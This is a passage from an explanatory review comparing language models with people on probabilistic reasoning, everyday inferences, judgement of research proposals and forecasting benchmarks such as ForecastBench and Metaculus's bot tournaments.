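| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61.2% |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 | 60.1% |
| Grok 3 Mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 | 61.5% |

Across the eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by an average of 10.9 points, from about 14, and the sampling loss by 3.0 points, from about 8. The inference loss also fell more in proportion, by nearly four-fifths compared with little more than a third for the sampling loss.

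The strongest models scored about the same as people overall, but lost points for different reasons. With extended reasoning, models lost an average of 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference, whereas people lost more through inference. Every model had a larger sampling loss than people at every level of effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, at 2.8 points, was the only case where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may sample as well as people do.

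The benefit of reasoning is clearest in longer games. With extended reasoning, models' accuracy was 40 percentage points higher in the longest games than in the shortest, almost matching the best strategy's gain of 41.7. Among the models that had to answer immediately with a single letter, only GPT-4.1 Mini gained more than 5 points, while the others made almost no use of the extra evidence.

Guiomar and colleagues argue that more computation does not explain why inference improved more than sampling. At high effort, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or word fragments) before each press, but only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer. However, the gains of 10.9 points for inference and 3.0 for sampling are averages over eight models. For gpt-oss-20b, high effort cut the inference loss by about 7 points and the sampling loss by about 6, a much smaller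 difference.

The interface may explain part of the sampling gap. People used a screen that did not let them press hidden buttons, while the models replied in text and sometimes wasted a turn by choosing one. But across all the models, poor memory and weak use of the evidence stood out as predictors of sampling loss, while choosing hidden buttons did not.

The first version of the paper also compared the models with the best quarter of the participants, who scored about 7 points above the human average. Luck could account for most of that lead, because a player whose true success rate is 61% will typically score about 5 points above or below it over 100 games. If all 46 people had been equally skilled, the top quarter would still have averaged about 6 points above the group. The highest scorer got about 77%, well above what perfect play achieves on average. Without a retest on new games,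 the average of all 46 is the safer human baseline.

### Memory, strategy and bias

To describe how each player turned colours into choices, the researchers fitted a formula to the choices themselves. For each button, it multiplies together the factors from the worked example (1.8 for every red and one-fifth for every green) and then allows for three kinds of departure from Bayes' rule. Leaving out some details, the final answer follows this pattern, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

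chance of naming a button ∝ bias towards it × (its remembered evidence)^sharpness

The memory parameter determines how much each press counts. All presses count equally when it is zero, older presses count less when it is positive, and the earliest presses count most when it is negative.

Strategy is how sharply a player acts on the evidence. After two reds on A, A has a 52% chance of being right, and a player with a sharpness of 1 would name it 52% of the time. At 1.7, the fitted value for people, the player would name A about 71% of the time. At very high values, the player always names the most likely option, which is the best policy.

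Bias is a preference for certain buttons regardless of the colours they show. An unbiased player would give each button 25% of the weight when choosing which to press. At low effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave button A 74%, while people gave it 28%.

A similar formula describes the presses, except that sharpness grows as the game goes on.

| Player | Memory | Sharpness of final answer | Greatest sharpness when sampling |
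|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0.00 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| People | 0.08 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | −0.02 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | −2.34 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | −0.05 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The value of 0.08 for people means a press from ten rounds earlier counted a little under half as much as the latest one. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the second press counted about a tenth as much as the first. With extended reasoning, its memory was close to perfect. When choosing what to press, people had more than twice the sharpness of any model using extended reasoning, which is consistent with their smaller sampling loss.

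### What choices reveal about the process behind them

By these measures, extended reasoning makes models more like people. With it, all eight models had a final-answer sharpness between 1.6 and 2.1, close to the human value of 1.7. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, resembled people less and did little better than guessing.

In February 2026, the paper's abstract described the models' changing beliefs as "strikingly human-like". A later abstract for a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, omits that phrase and calls the formula a "behavioral model" instead of a "mechanistic model". It keeps the claim that reasoning moves models towards "human-like regimes" of weighing evidence and acting on it.

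The milder wording fits the results better. Models using extended reasoning had half the inference loss of people, so they were better than people at this part of the game. Their fitted values were also more similar to people's, but any two good reasoners will look alike in a game where the evidence usually favours one answer.

Different methods can also lead to the same choice. In one game of 15 presses, A had shown three reds and a green, and C had shown five reds and two greens. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote only that C had come up red twice, and named C. At high effort, it counted every button's colours, compared the shares of red (75% for A, 71% for C) and correctly named A. Bayes' rule also favours A, by 44% to 29%.

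Comparing shares can give a different answer from Bayes' rule, though. If one button has shown a single red and another has shown five reds and a green, the first has the larger share of red, but the second is about twice as likely to be the biased one. Guiomar and colleagues warn that a model's written working does not always reflect how it reached its answer. If the working in this game was accurate, the model used a method that the fitted formula does not include.

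The formula predicted people's choices better than a simple baseline in 98% of their games. But the baseline used only how often people chose each button, and almost any sensible account of the game would predict their choices better. A stronger test would compare the formula with alternatives such as counting shares, in games where the two methods predict different choices.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b. In an example game, the evidence first favoured C and later A, and when the model used extended reasoning, this activity also shifted from C towards A. This suggests that the model keeps track of a current favourite, but many methods of choosing a favourite would produce the same shift. To show that the model uses something like the formula, researchers would have to alter the activity and check whether the model's choices change as the formula predicts.

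### Combining text and images

Evidence can also come in several forms at once, some more reliable than others. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models on tasks borrowed from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as length and duration. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation. In the first three tasks, they got a text version, an image, or both. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in every model except GPT-5 Mini, where they could only set it to the lowest level.

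If the errors in the two sources are independent, the best weighted average gives each source a weight that depends on how much its estimates vary:

weight on text = (1 ÷ text variance) ÷ (1 ÷ text variance + 1 ÷ image variance)

If estimates from the text are typically off by 1 cm and estimates from the image by 2 cm, the text should get 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate will typically be off by about 0.9 cm. Equal weights would give an error of about 1.1 cm, which is worse than using the text alone. Earlier experiments found that people combine sight and touch in roughly the best way.

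GPT-5 Mini was one of the most accurate models but combined its sources poorly. On the winding path, its error from text alone was about 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range, while its error from the image alone was about 20%. An error 20 times as large means a variance 400 times as large, so the image should have received only about 0.25% of the weight. When GPT-5 Mini had both, the image still affected its answers. Adding a poor photograph to a precise description could therefore make its answer worse, and a test of overall accuracy would not reveal this weakness.

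When given text and images together, Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its answers to each alone. This is possible because a model that sees both can use one to interpret the other. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model combines cues more efficiently than some biological systems, including people. They based the comparison with people on earlier research and did not report how well their own participants combined text with images.

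The study also shows how hard it is to recognise Bayesian reasoning from answers alone. When people estimate a series of lengths, they tend to place each one too close to the middle of the range. The Bayesian explanation is that they mix what they see with what they expect:

estimate = w × perceived length + (1 − w) × expected length

Some models show the same pattern. But this equation describes a straight line, and any tendency to shift towards a fixed number would produce the same line.

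Ma and colleagues therefore changed the conditions and checked whether the models relied more on their expectations when they should, for instance when an image was blurry. With five changes in each of three tasks, scores could range from −15 to 15. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, at 11.9, although it handled the winding path poorly. The score counts only the direction of each change, so a model can get the maximum score while adjusting far too little. One of the five changes was an instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a response to it is weak evidence that the models reason this way unprompted. The researchers say they have evidence about the models' behaviour but not about how the models produce it.

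### People against an ideal calculation

People sometimes do better than Bayes' rule seems to allow. *Trust Your Gut* (Koonchanok, Papka and Reda, 2024) asked 222 people about 24 relationships, such as the one between time on social media and hours of sleep. Participants used sliders to show how strong they thought each relationship was and how sure they were. They then saw a chart of 7, 15 or 30 data points and could revise their answers. The researchers compared the revised answers with two Bayesian calculations from the same data, one starting from the participant's own first answer and the other from no opinion.

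When the chart showed the relationship accurately, the calculation that used the participant's first answer came about twice as close to the truth as the participant did. This advantage shrank as charts became more misleading. On charts whose correlation was off by 0.4, participants came 1.7 times closer to the truth than that calculation and 4 times closer than the calculation that used no starting opinion. About 14% of charts were off by at least that much.

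People did better on these charts because they changed their minds less. Suppose two things are unrelated and someone correctly expects no relationship, but a chart happens to show one of strength 0.4. A Bayesian calculation that moves halfway towards the chart gives 0.2, while a sceptic who moves a quarter of the way reaches 0.1, which is closer to the truth. If the true strength were 0.4, as the chart shows, the calculation's 0.2 would be closer. The Bayesian calculation is meant to do best on average, so doing worse than people on charts chosen for being misleading does not show that it is a poor method.

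The design also favoured people who trusted their first opinion. Koonchanok and colleagues took the "true" relationships from the average beliefs of 61 online workers, not from real data on sleep or social media. A participant who shared the popular view started close to the right answer, so ignoring a surprising chart helped. On questions where the workers had disagreed, misleading charts pulled participants further from the truth. On a question where most people are wrong, ignoring surprising charts would stop them from correcting their mistake.

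People were also more overconfident than either calculation, and their accuracy varied more. In a second experiment, with 148 people, the relationships themselves were less certain, but people still did not catch up.

In a shorter workshop paper with 74 participants, *Could Humans Outshine AI in Visual Data Analysis?*, Koonchanok and Reda (2024) call the Bayesian calculation an "ideal AI machine". But neither paper tested an AI system, and language models often depart from Bayes' rule. A model trained on human writing may also share popular beliefs, so it could resist misleading charts for the same reason people did.

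Both papers propose that statistical software handle large, reliable datasets and that people judge small, noisy ones. To get the full benefit, an analyst would need to know which charts are misleading. The researchers could identify them only because they had set the true relationships themselves.

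## Comparisons where no answer is known to be right

Suppose there was an accident on the highway. How likely is it that traffic was worse than usual? Nobody can look up the answer, because the accident is imaginary. Someone could count how many recorded accidents caused delays, but nobody has done the same for the thousands of similar everyday judgements. Researchers testing a model on such questions can only compare its answers with people's.

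The resulting score measures how closely the model agrees with people. Any departure from the human answers is an error if the goal is to predict what people will say. But a model that departs from them could have better or worse judgement than people, because the human answers are only evidence of what is right, and nobody has checked them.

### 210 everyday inferences

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, built a test of this kind called ProbCOPA. They adapted a 2011 test that describes a situation, such as a drought, and asks which of two effects is more likely, such as the crops dying or the water becoming contaminated. Each question in the 2011 test has an official answer. ProbCOPA takes 105 of its situations and asks separately how likely each effect is, which makes 210 questions.

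The researchers recruited 328 native English speakers online. After five practice questions with feedback, participants rated each effect from 0 to 100 on a slider, with a guide that matched numbers to words (66 to 84 meant "likely"). Between 25 and 30 people rated each question. Eight models that reason before answering, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1, got the same guide and answered every question 30 times.

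As a baseline for how much ratings differ between two groups of people, 30 new people rated 30 of the same questions. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the first group's.

Kamath and colleagues compared sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. A large distance can mean that the model's typical answer is different, that its answers vary less, or both.

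The models' answers were much further from the first group's than the second group's were, because both their typical answers and the spread of their answers differed. Their typical answers were close to people's when people thought an effect very likely or very unlikely, but not when people thought it moderately likely. People's ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between, while the models rarely used the middle. Even GPT-5, which used it most, seldom gave a number near 50. Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on all 210 questions, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's.

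Kamath and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap on the 30 control questions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made the answers more varied, but models often began producing endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's. Asking the models to answer as particular people, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit, helped only a little. Changing the amount of reasoning from low to high did not significantly change any model's median answer to any question. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought them closer to people's answers, but not as close as the second human group's were.

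The models discussed other possibilities in 90 of the 100 samples of written reasoning that the researchers read. For example, when asked whether someone with a flat bicycle tyre pumped it up, one model noted that the person might have replaced the tyre or taken the bike to a shop. Most models also wrote more about questions on which people disagreed more.

### Many people or one model many times

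Kamath and colleagues think these results support earlier findings that language models are overconfident. The lack of variety in the models' answers is weak evidence of overconfidence.

The human ratings for each question came from different people who each answered once, while each model's ratings came from one system that answered 30 times. People disagree about traffic partly because they have driven on different roads, whereas repeated answers from one model differ only because of randomness in how it produces text. The closest human equivalent would be one person answering the same question 30 times and forgetting each answer before giving the next.

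Suppose people's settled opinions about the accident have a standard deviation of 18 points, and each person's answer also varies by 8 points from one occasion to another. The standard deviation of the group's ratings is then:

√(18² + 8²) ≈ 19.7

A model whose answers varied by 8 points would vary as much as one person, but less than half as much as the group. The second human group doesn't show how much one person's answers vary, because each person in it also answered only once. The pooled answers of eight models are a fairer match for a group, and they still varied less. But eight models that learned from much of the same text are probably less diverse than eight people.

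Variety is also a poor measure of confidence. If a model always answers 50, its answers don't vary, but each one expresses complete uncertainty about the effect. A model that answers 5 half the time and 95 the other half gives widely varying answers, even though each one expresses high confidence.

The models' avoidance of the middle is better evidence of overconfidence, because it concerns the probabilities themselves, but ProbCOPA lacks the actual frequencies needed to confirm it. A forecaster is overconfident only if its probabilities are more extreme than those frequencies. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that traffic gets worse after an accident, and people estimate 70%. If traffic gets worse after 90% of accidents, the people were too cautious.

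The models may also have seen the 2011 test in training. A model that had memorized which effect was the official answer would tend to rate that effect high and the other low. Kamath and colleagues doubt that the models had learned their new version of the task, but accept that familiar sentences could have affected the answers.

Median human ratings near 50 also need careful interpretation, because the individual ratings behind them were always widely scattered. People did not seem to split into two opposing camps, though with fewer than 30 ratings per question, a statistical test could easily miss such a split. People also tended to take longer on questions they disagreed about, which suggests that these questions were hard and that the scatter was not just due to carelessness.

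The study is therefore good evidence that these models are poor substitutes for a sample of people, but it cannot show whether the models' judgements about droughts and accidents are worse than people's.

### Training that makes models less like people

Some of the difference may come from how companies train models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and the result is called a "base model". Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions or reasons step by step.

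Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this second stage in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A model reads a transcript, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each response the participant made. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

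Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose option B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average score of 0.61, where lower is better, while one that gives A 95% has a score of 0.93. Both models favour A, as most people do, but the second does worse because it underestimates how often people choose B.

In three families of open models, post-trained versions almost always predicted people less well than their base models did. The average loss was 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason, 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions, and 0.07 for those trained to handle images. These losses are consistent but small, since psychologists usually call even 0.2 a small effect. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better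 at predicting people.

Reduced variety after post-training, as in the model that gives A 95%, cannot be the whole explanation for the poorer match with people. If it were, models' first choices would still match people's as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that these matched less often too. They suggest that base models learn human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. The match fell most in experiments on reasoning and language, which fits this account but does not prove it.

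The study measured the probability of each response directly, without letting the model write out any reasoning first, so it did not test reasoning models as people normally use them. It also covered only open models, so its results do not show how much post-training changes the leading commercial ones.

Giving a model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, changed the quality of its predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Personas also had little effect in ProbCOPA and the GPT-5 election study.

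Further training does not always make models less human-like. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in earlier experiments, was 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model at predicting people on new tasks. Yet the same model did little better than guessing in the four-button game. Predicting a person's next choice from a record of their earlier ones may be a different skill from playing a game as a person would.

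### When a loss of likeness matters

A model that has to simulate or predict people has a serious fault if it behaves unlike them. Binz and colleagues hope that human-like models could play patients for trainee psychiatrists, help teachers plan around students' mistakes, and show how the public would respond to a new policy. If a tax office tests a letter on simulated citizens who read every line, it will learn little about how people who skim it will respond.

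Ryan Liu and colleagues found an error of this kind in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). They compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large set of human choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would follow expected value, the average payoff of an option, more closely than they do. For example, a 50% chance of £100 has an expected value of £50, so such a model would tend to predict that people will prefer it to a certain £45, but many people would take the £45. That can be a sensible choice for someone who needs the money today, so "more rational" in the title means closer to one particular theory of choice.

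People make a similar mistake about each other. When they infer what someone wants from a choice that person made, they tend to assume the choice was rational, and the models' inferences closely matched theirs. The models therefore matched people's expectations of others better than they predicted people's actual choices.

An AI can give better advice by reasoning less like a person. A woman with a positive mammogram is better off hearing the correct chance that she has cancer, 7.8%, than the 75% that most physicians gave. But an adviser also has to anticipate how she will understand the number and what she will do next, and a model that predicts she will reason perfectly may explain it badly. Binz and colleagues complain that developers currently train models only to get the right answer, not to anticipate the mistakes people are likely to make.

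### Experts as the standard

Some important judgements are hard to check, such as which research project deserves months of work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could make such choices in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The work came from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The researchers argue that for the tasks that are hardest to verify, human judgement has to serve as the correct answer. Experts often disagree, so the researchers looked for cases where they agree.

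Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

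| Preferences counted | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Working alone, the experts agreed little more often than chance, and discussion by itself did not increase agreement. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among those who had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, and the 83% figure comes from just 18 comparisons.

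The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a clear and confident preference, including pairs whose proposals were written for different questions. The models had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would pick it 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

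The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from luck.

The instructions told researchers to judge a proposal's quality and not how well it answered the question, but the models kept favoring proposals that answered it well, which caused part of the gap. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs written for different questions and did much worse on pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

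The wording of the task also affected the results. The main results come from asking models to predict what the researchers would prefer. When the models were asked for their own preference instead, Opus 5's agreement with the labels rose from 51% to 62%, while Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. Predicting experts' preferences and judging research are different tasks, and scoring both by agreement doesn't show which one a model is bad at.

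Newer and more capable models did not clearly do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that they were among the strongest models on general tests of how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own. With only 92 pairs, differences of this size could be luck. The lowest score, 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also within the range expected from guessing. A score well below 40% would mean that the model consistently preferred what the researchers rejected.

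### When the experts may be wrong

The 77% measures how often experts agree with each other, and how often they are right depends on why they agree. Suppose every pair contains one proposal that really is better, and that experts make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability r, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77, so r ≈ 0.87

A perfect judge would then match the experts' labels 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

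Now suppose that the experts share a fashion in research that favours the better proposal in only 70% of pairs. Each expert follows the fashion 87% of the time. They still agree with each other 77% of the time, but a perfect judge would match their labels only 65% of the time:

0.70 × 0.87 + 0.30 × 0.13 ≈ 0.65

In this case, a model that scored 60% could be almost perfect or nearly useless. Nobody knows how much the experts' errors overlap, but there are reasons to expect some. All ten experts came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and a single researcher provided 38 of the 92 labels.

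*IdeaTaste* (2026) extends the comparison to whole research communities. It asked six models to write proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of them with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. This makes it less likely that those ideas were brilliant ones the field had overlooked, although the reviewers could share their field's blind spots.

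Experimental results could provide a more independent check. Baig and colleagues point to other work that measures research judgement by experimental outcomes or citation counts. A model could predict experimental results well but be bad at predicting what safety researchers like, so a low agreement score doesn't prove poor judgement.

The recorded discussions between the TASTE researchers suggest that experiments could replace only some expert opinion. About 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and experiments could settle many of those. But 21% came from giving different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success, and no experiment can show which weighting is right.

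## Forecasting contests between people and AI

A forecast of a future event can eventually be checked against what happens, whereas experts can agree about which research proposal is better and still be wrong. A model also cannot have memorised the outcome, as it may have memorised the answer to the Linda problem.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing the forecasts of human experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how Tetlock collected political and economic predictions, waited for the outcomes, and found that specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of skilled forecasters, the superforecasters. Harford notes that experts and language models are both good at making a prediction sound reasonable. Comparing predictions with outcomes helps to show whether the reasons behind them were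 good.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the two types of question.

Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a computer generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the past year. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One example is whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Past records are very useful for answering the question about riots, but much less useful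 for the one about Mars. The two types count equally in the overall score.

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered a set of questions once, in July 2024. Most of the AI systems have answered other questions since then, and their Brier scores would look better if those questions happened to be easier. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's own error on the day the forecasts were due:

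adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − market's squared error

Suppose the market gives an event a 90% chance, a forecaster gives it 80%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.01 for the market and 0.04 for the forecaster, so the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.03, which means the forecaster did worse than the market. On a harder question, the market gives 40%, the forecaster gives 50%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.25, so the adjusted score is −0.11. The forecaster's error is larger on the second question, but the adjusted score is better because the market's error is larger still.

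For dataset questions, which have no market price, ForecastBench treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's skill and a question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the scores together. The superforecasters and the newest models answered no questions in common, so they can only be compared through older models. If the superforecasters beat an early model by 0.03 on one set of questions, and a new model beats the same early model by 0.02 on another, then the superforecasters lead the new model by about 0.01. Each extra step in such a comparison adds uncertainty.

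Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported its results on a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. In the autumn of 2026, Harford reported 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The best people and the best AI systems were therefore both far from perfect, since a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that did not.

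### Likely parity in July 2026

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, about four months ahead of that estimate. The top AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and gives a final probability.

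The institute tested whether the leading systems' scores differed from the superforecasters' by more than luck would explain. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. None of these results shows that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a small but real human lead could easily produce a p-value of 0.14.

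The institute similarly warns that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI victory. It also says that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that its comparison with people who last answered in 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first named AI entry to do so. A preliminary leaderboard showed 17 entries ahead of the superforecasters, but it covers only dataset questions, and its early rankings can change. Three of four Google DeepMind models that were ahead in March had fallen behind by mid-April.

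### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, disputes that AI has caught up. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but others can check most of its objections. It set out the main ones in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* in April 2026 and answered the July announcement in *Not So Fast*.

One objection is that the superforecasters worked under poor conditions, answering many questions under severe time pressure and mostly alone. About eight people answered each question. The company says even its basic commercial forecasts use at least 16 people, who discuss the question and revise their answers as news arrives. It also cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. If teams would also have done better here, the AI systems have matched a group of skilled people working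 quickly, but not the best that such people can do.

AI developers have also had two years to study how the dataset questions work, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time. However, learning how a statistical agency's figures usually move is useful to a system if the real task involves similar figures.

The difference in questions seems to have had little effect on the superforecasters' score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous author, checked whether they had received an unusually favourable mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. However, only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, and together these count as much towards the overall score as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

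New human forecasts would address the objection better than any correction. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but it did not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment argues that another round run the same way would update the baseline but not fix the conditions.

In April, the company reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Cassi's system first overtook them on 29 June, and by August it led by 76.6 to 75.6.

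The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points between April and August, but they had not become worse at forecasting, since their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The index fell because ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions when it converts adjusted scores to the index, and that average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077. Readers can therefore use the index to compare two forecasters on the same day, but not to compare one forecaster's scores from different months.

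Good Judgment also complains that many market questions need little judgement about unfamiliar events. Its examples are whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

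ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, while the company's clients often want a range of possible values or a choice among several outcomes. The institute acknowledges this limit and planned to add questions about ranges in the fall.

### Copying the market price

The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying other people's forecasts. On the main leaderboard, entrants get the market price for each market question from about ten days before forecasts are due. Prediction markets are fairly accurate, so repeating the price earns a decent score. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

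More advanced systems can look up newer prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that Cassi's system compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered the forecast if the two were far apart, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Using the price makes sense for a forecaster who wants to be accurate, but a good score then partly reflects the judgement of the market's traders.

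ForecastBench also ran its own simple models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Their median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models typically made the forecast worse by adjusting it.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some discussed them when explaining their forecasts. Copying is a reason to doubt that market scores measure independent judgement, but access to the prices was not an advantage unique to the AI systems. It is more useful to compare how much each forecaster improves on copying the market price. By August, the superforecasters were 4.7 points above the score for copying, and Cassi's system was 5.7 points above it.

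Dominus tested whether 527 forecasters had beaten the market and found that 442 had done significantly worse. After correcting for the number of tests, it found none that had done significantly better. Dominus says the forecasters lost to the price they were shown, but its calculation uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate. This choice matters for forecasters who scored close to the market. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored no better than the newer price, while 204 scored no better than the older one.

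Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out in July because it was already scoring well on some of the same questions.

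Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company says that its superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's probability was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. One success like this is weak evidence of better judgement. A forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.0064, whereas the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score if there had been no cut.

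### The same questions for people and bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time, so it doesn't need to adjust for differences in question difficulty. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI bots compete for prizes, and ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions.

In the spring of 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered, so that lucky guesses on the 99 shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.

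The teams' head-to-head score is based on the logarithm of the probability each gave to the actual outcome. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did (for instance, 41% instead of 50%).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
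|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
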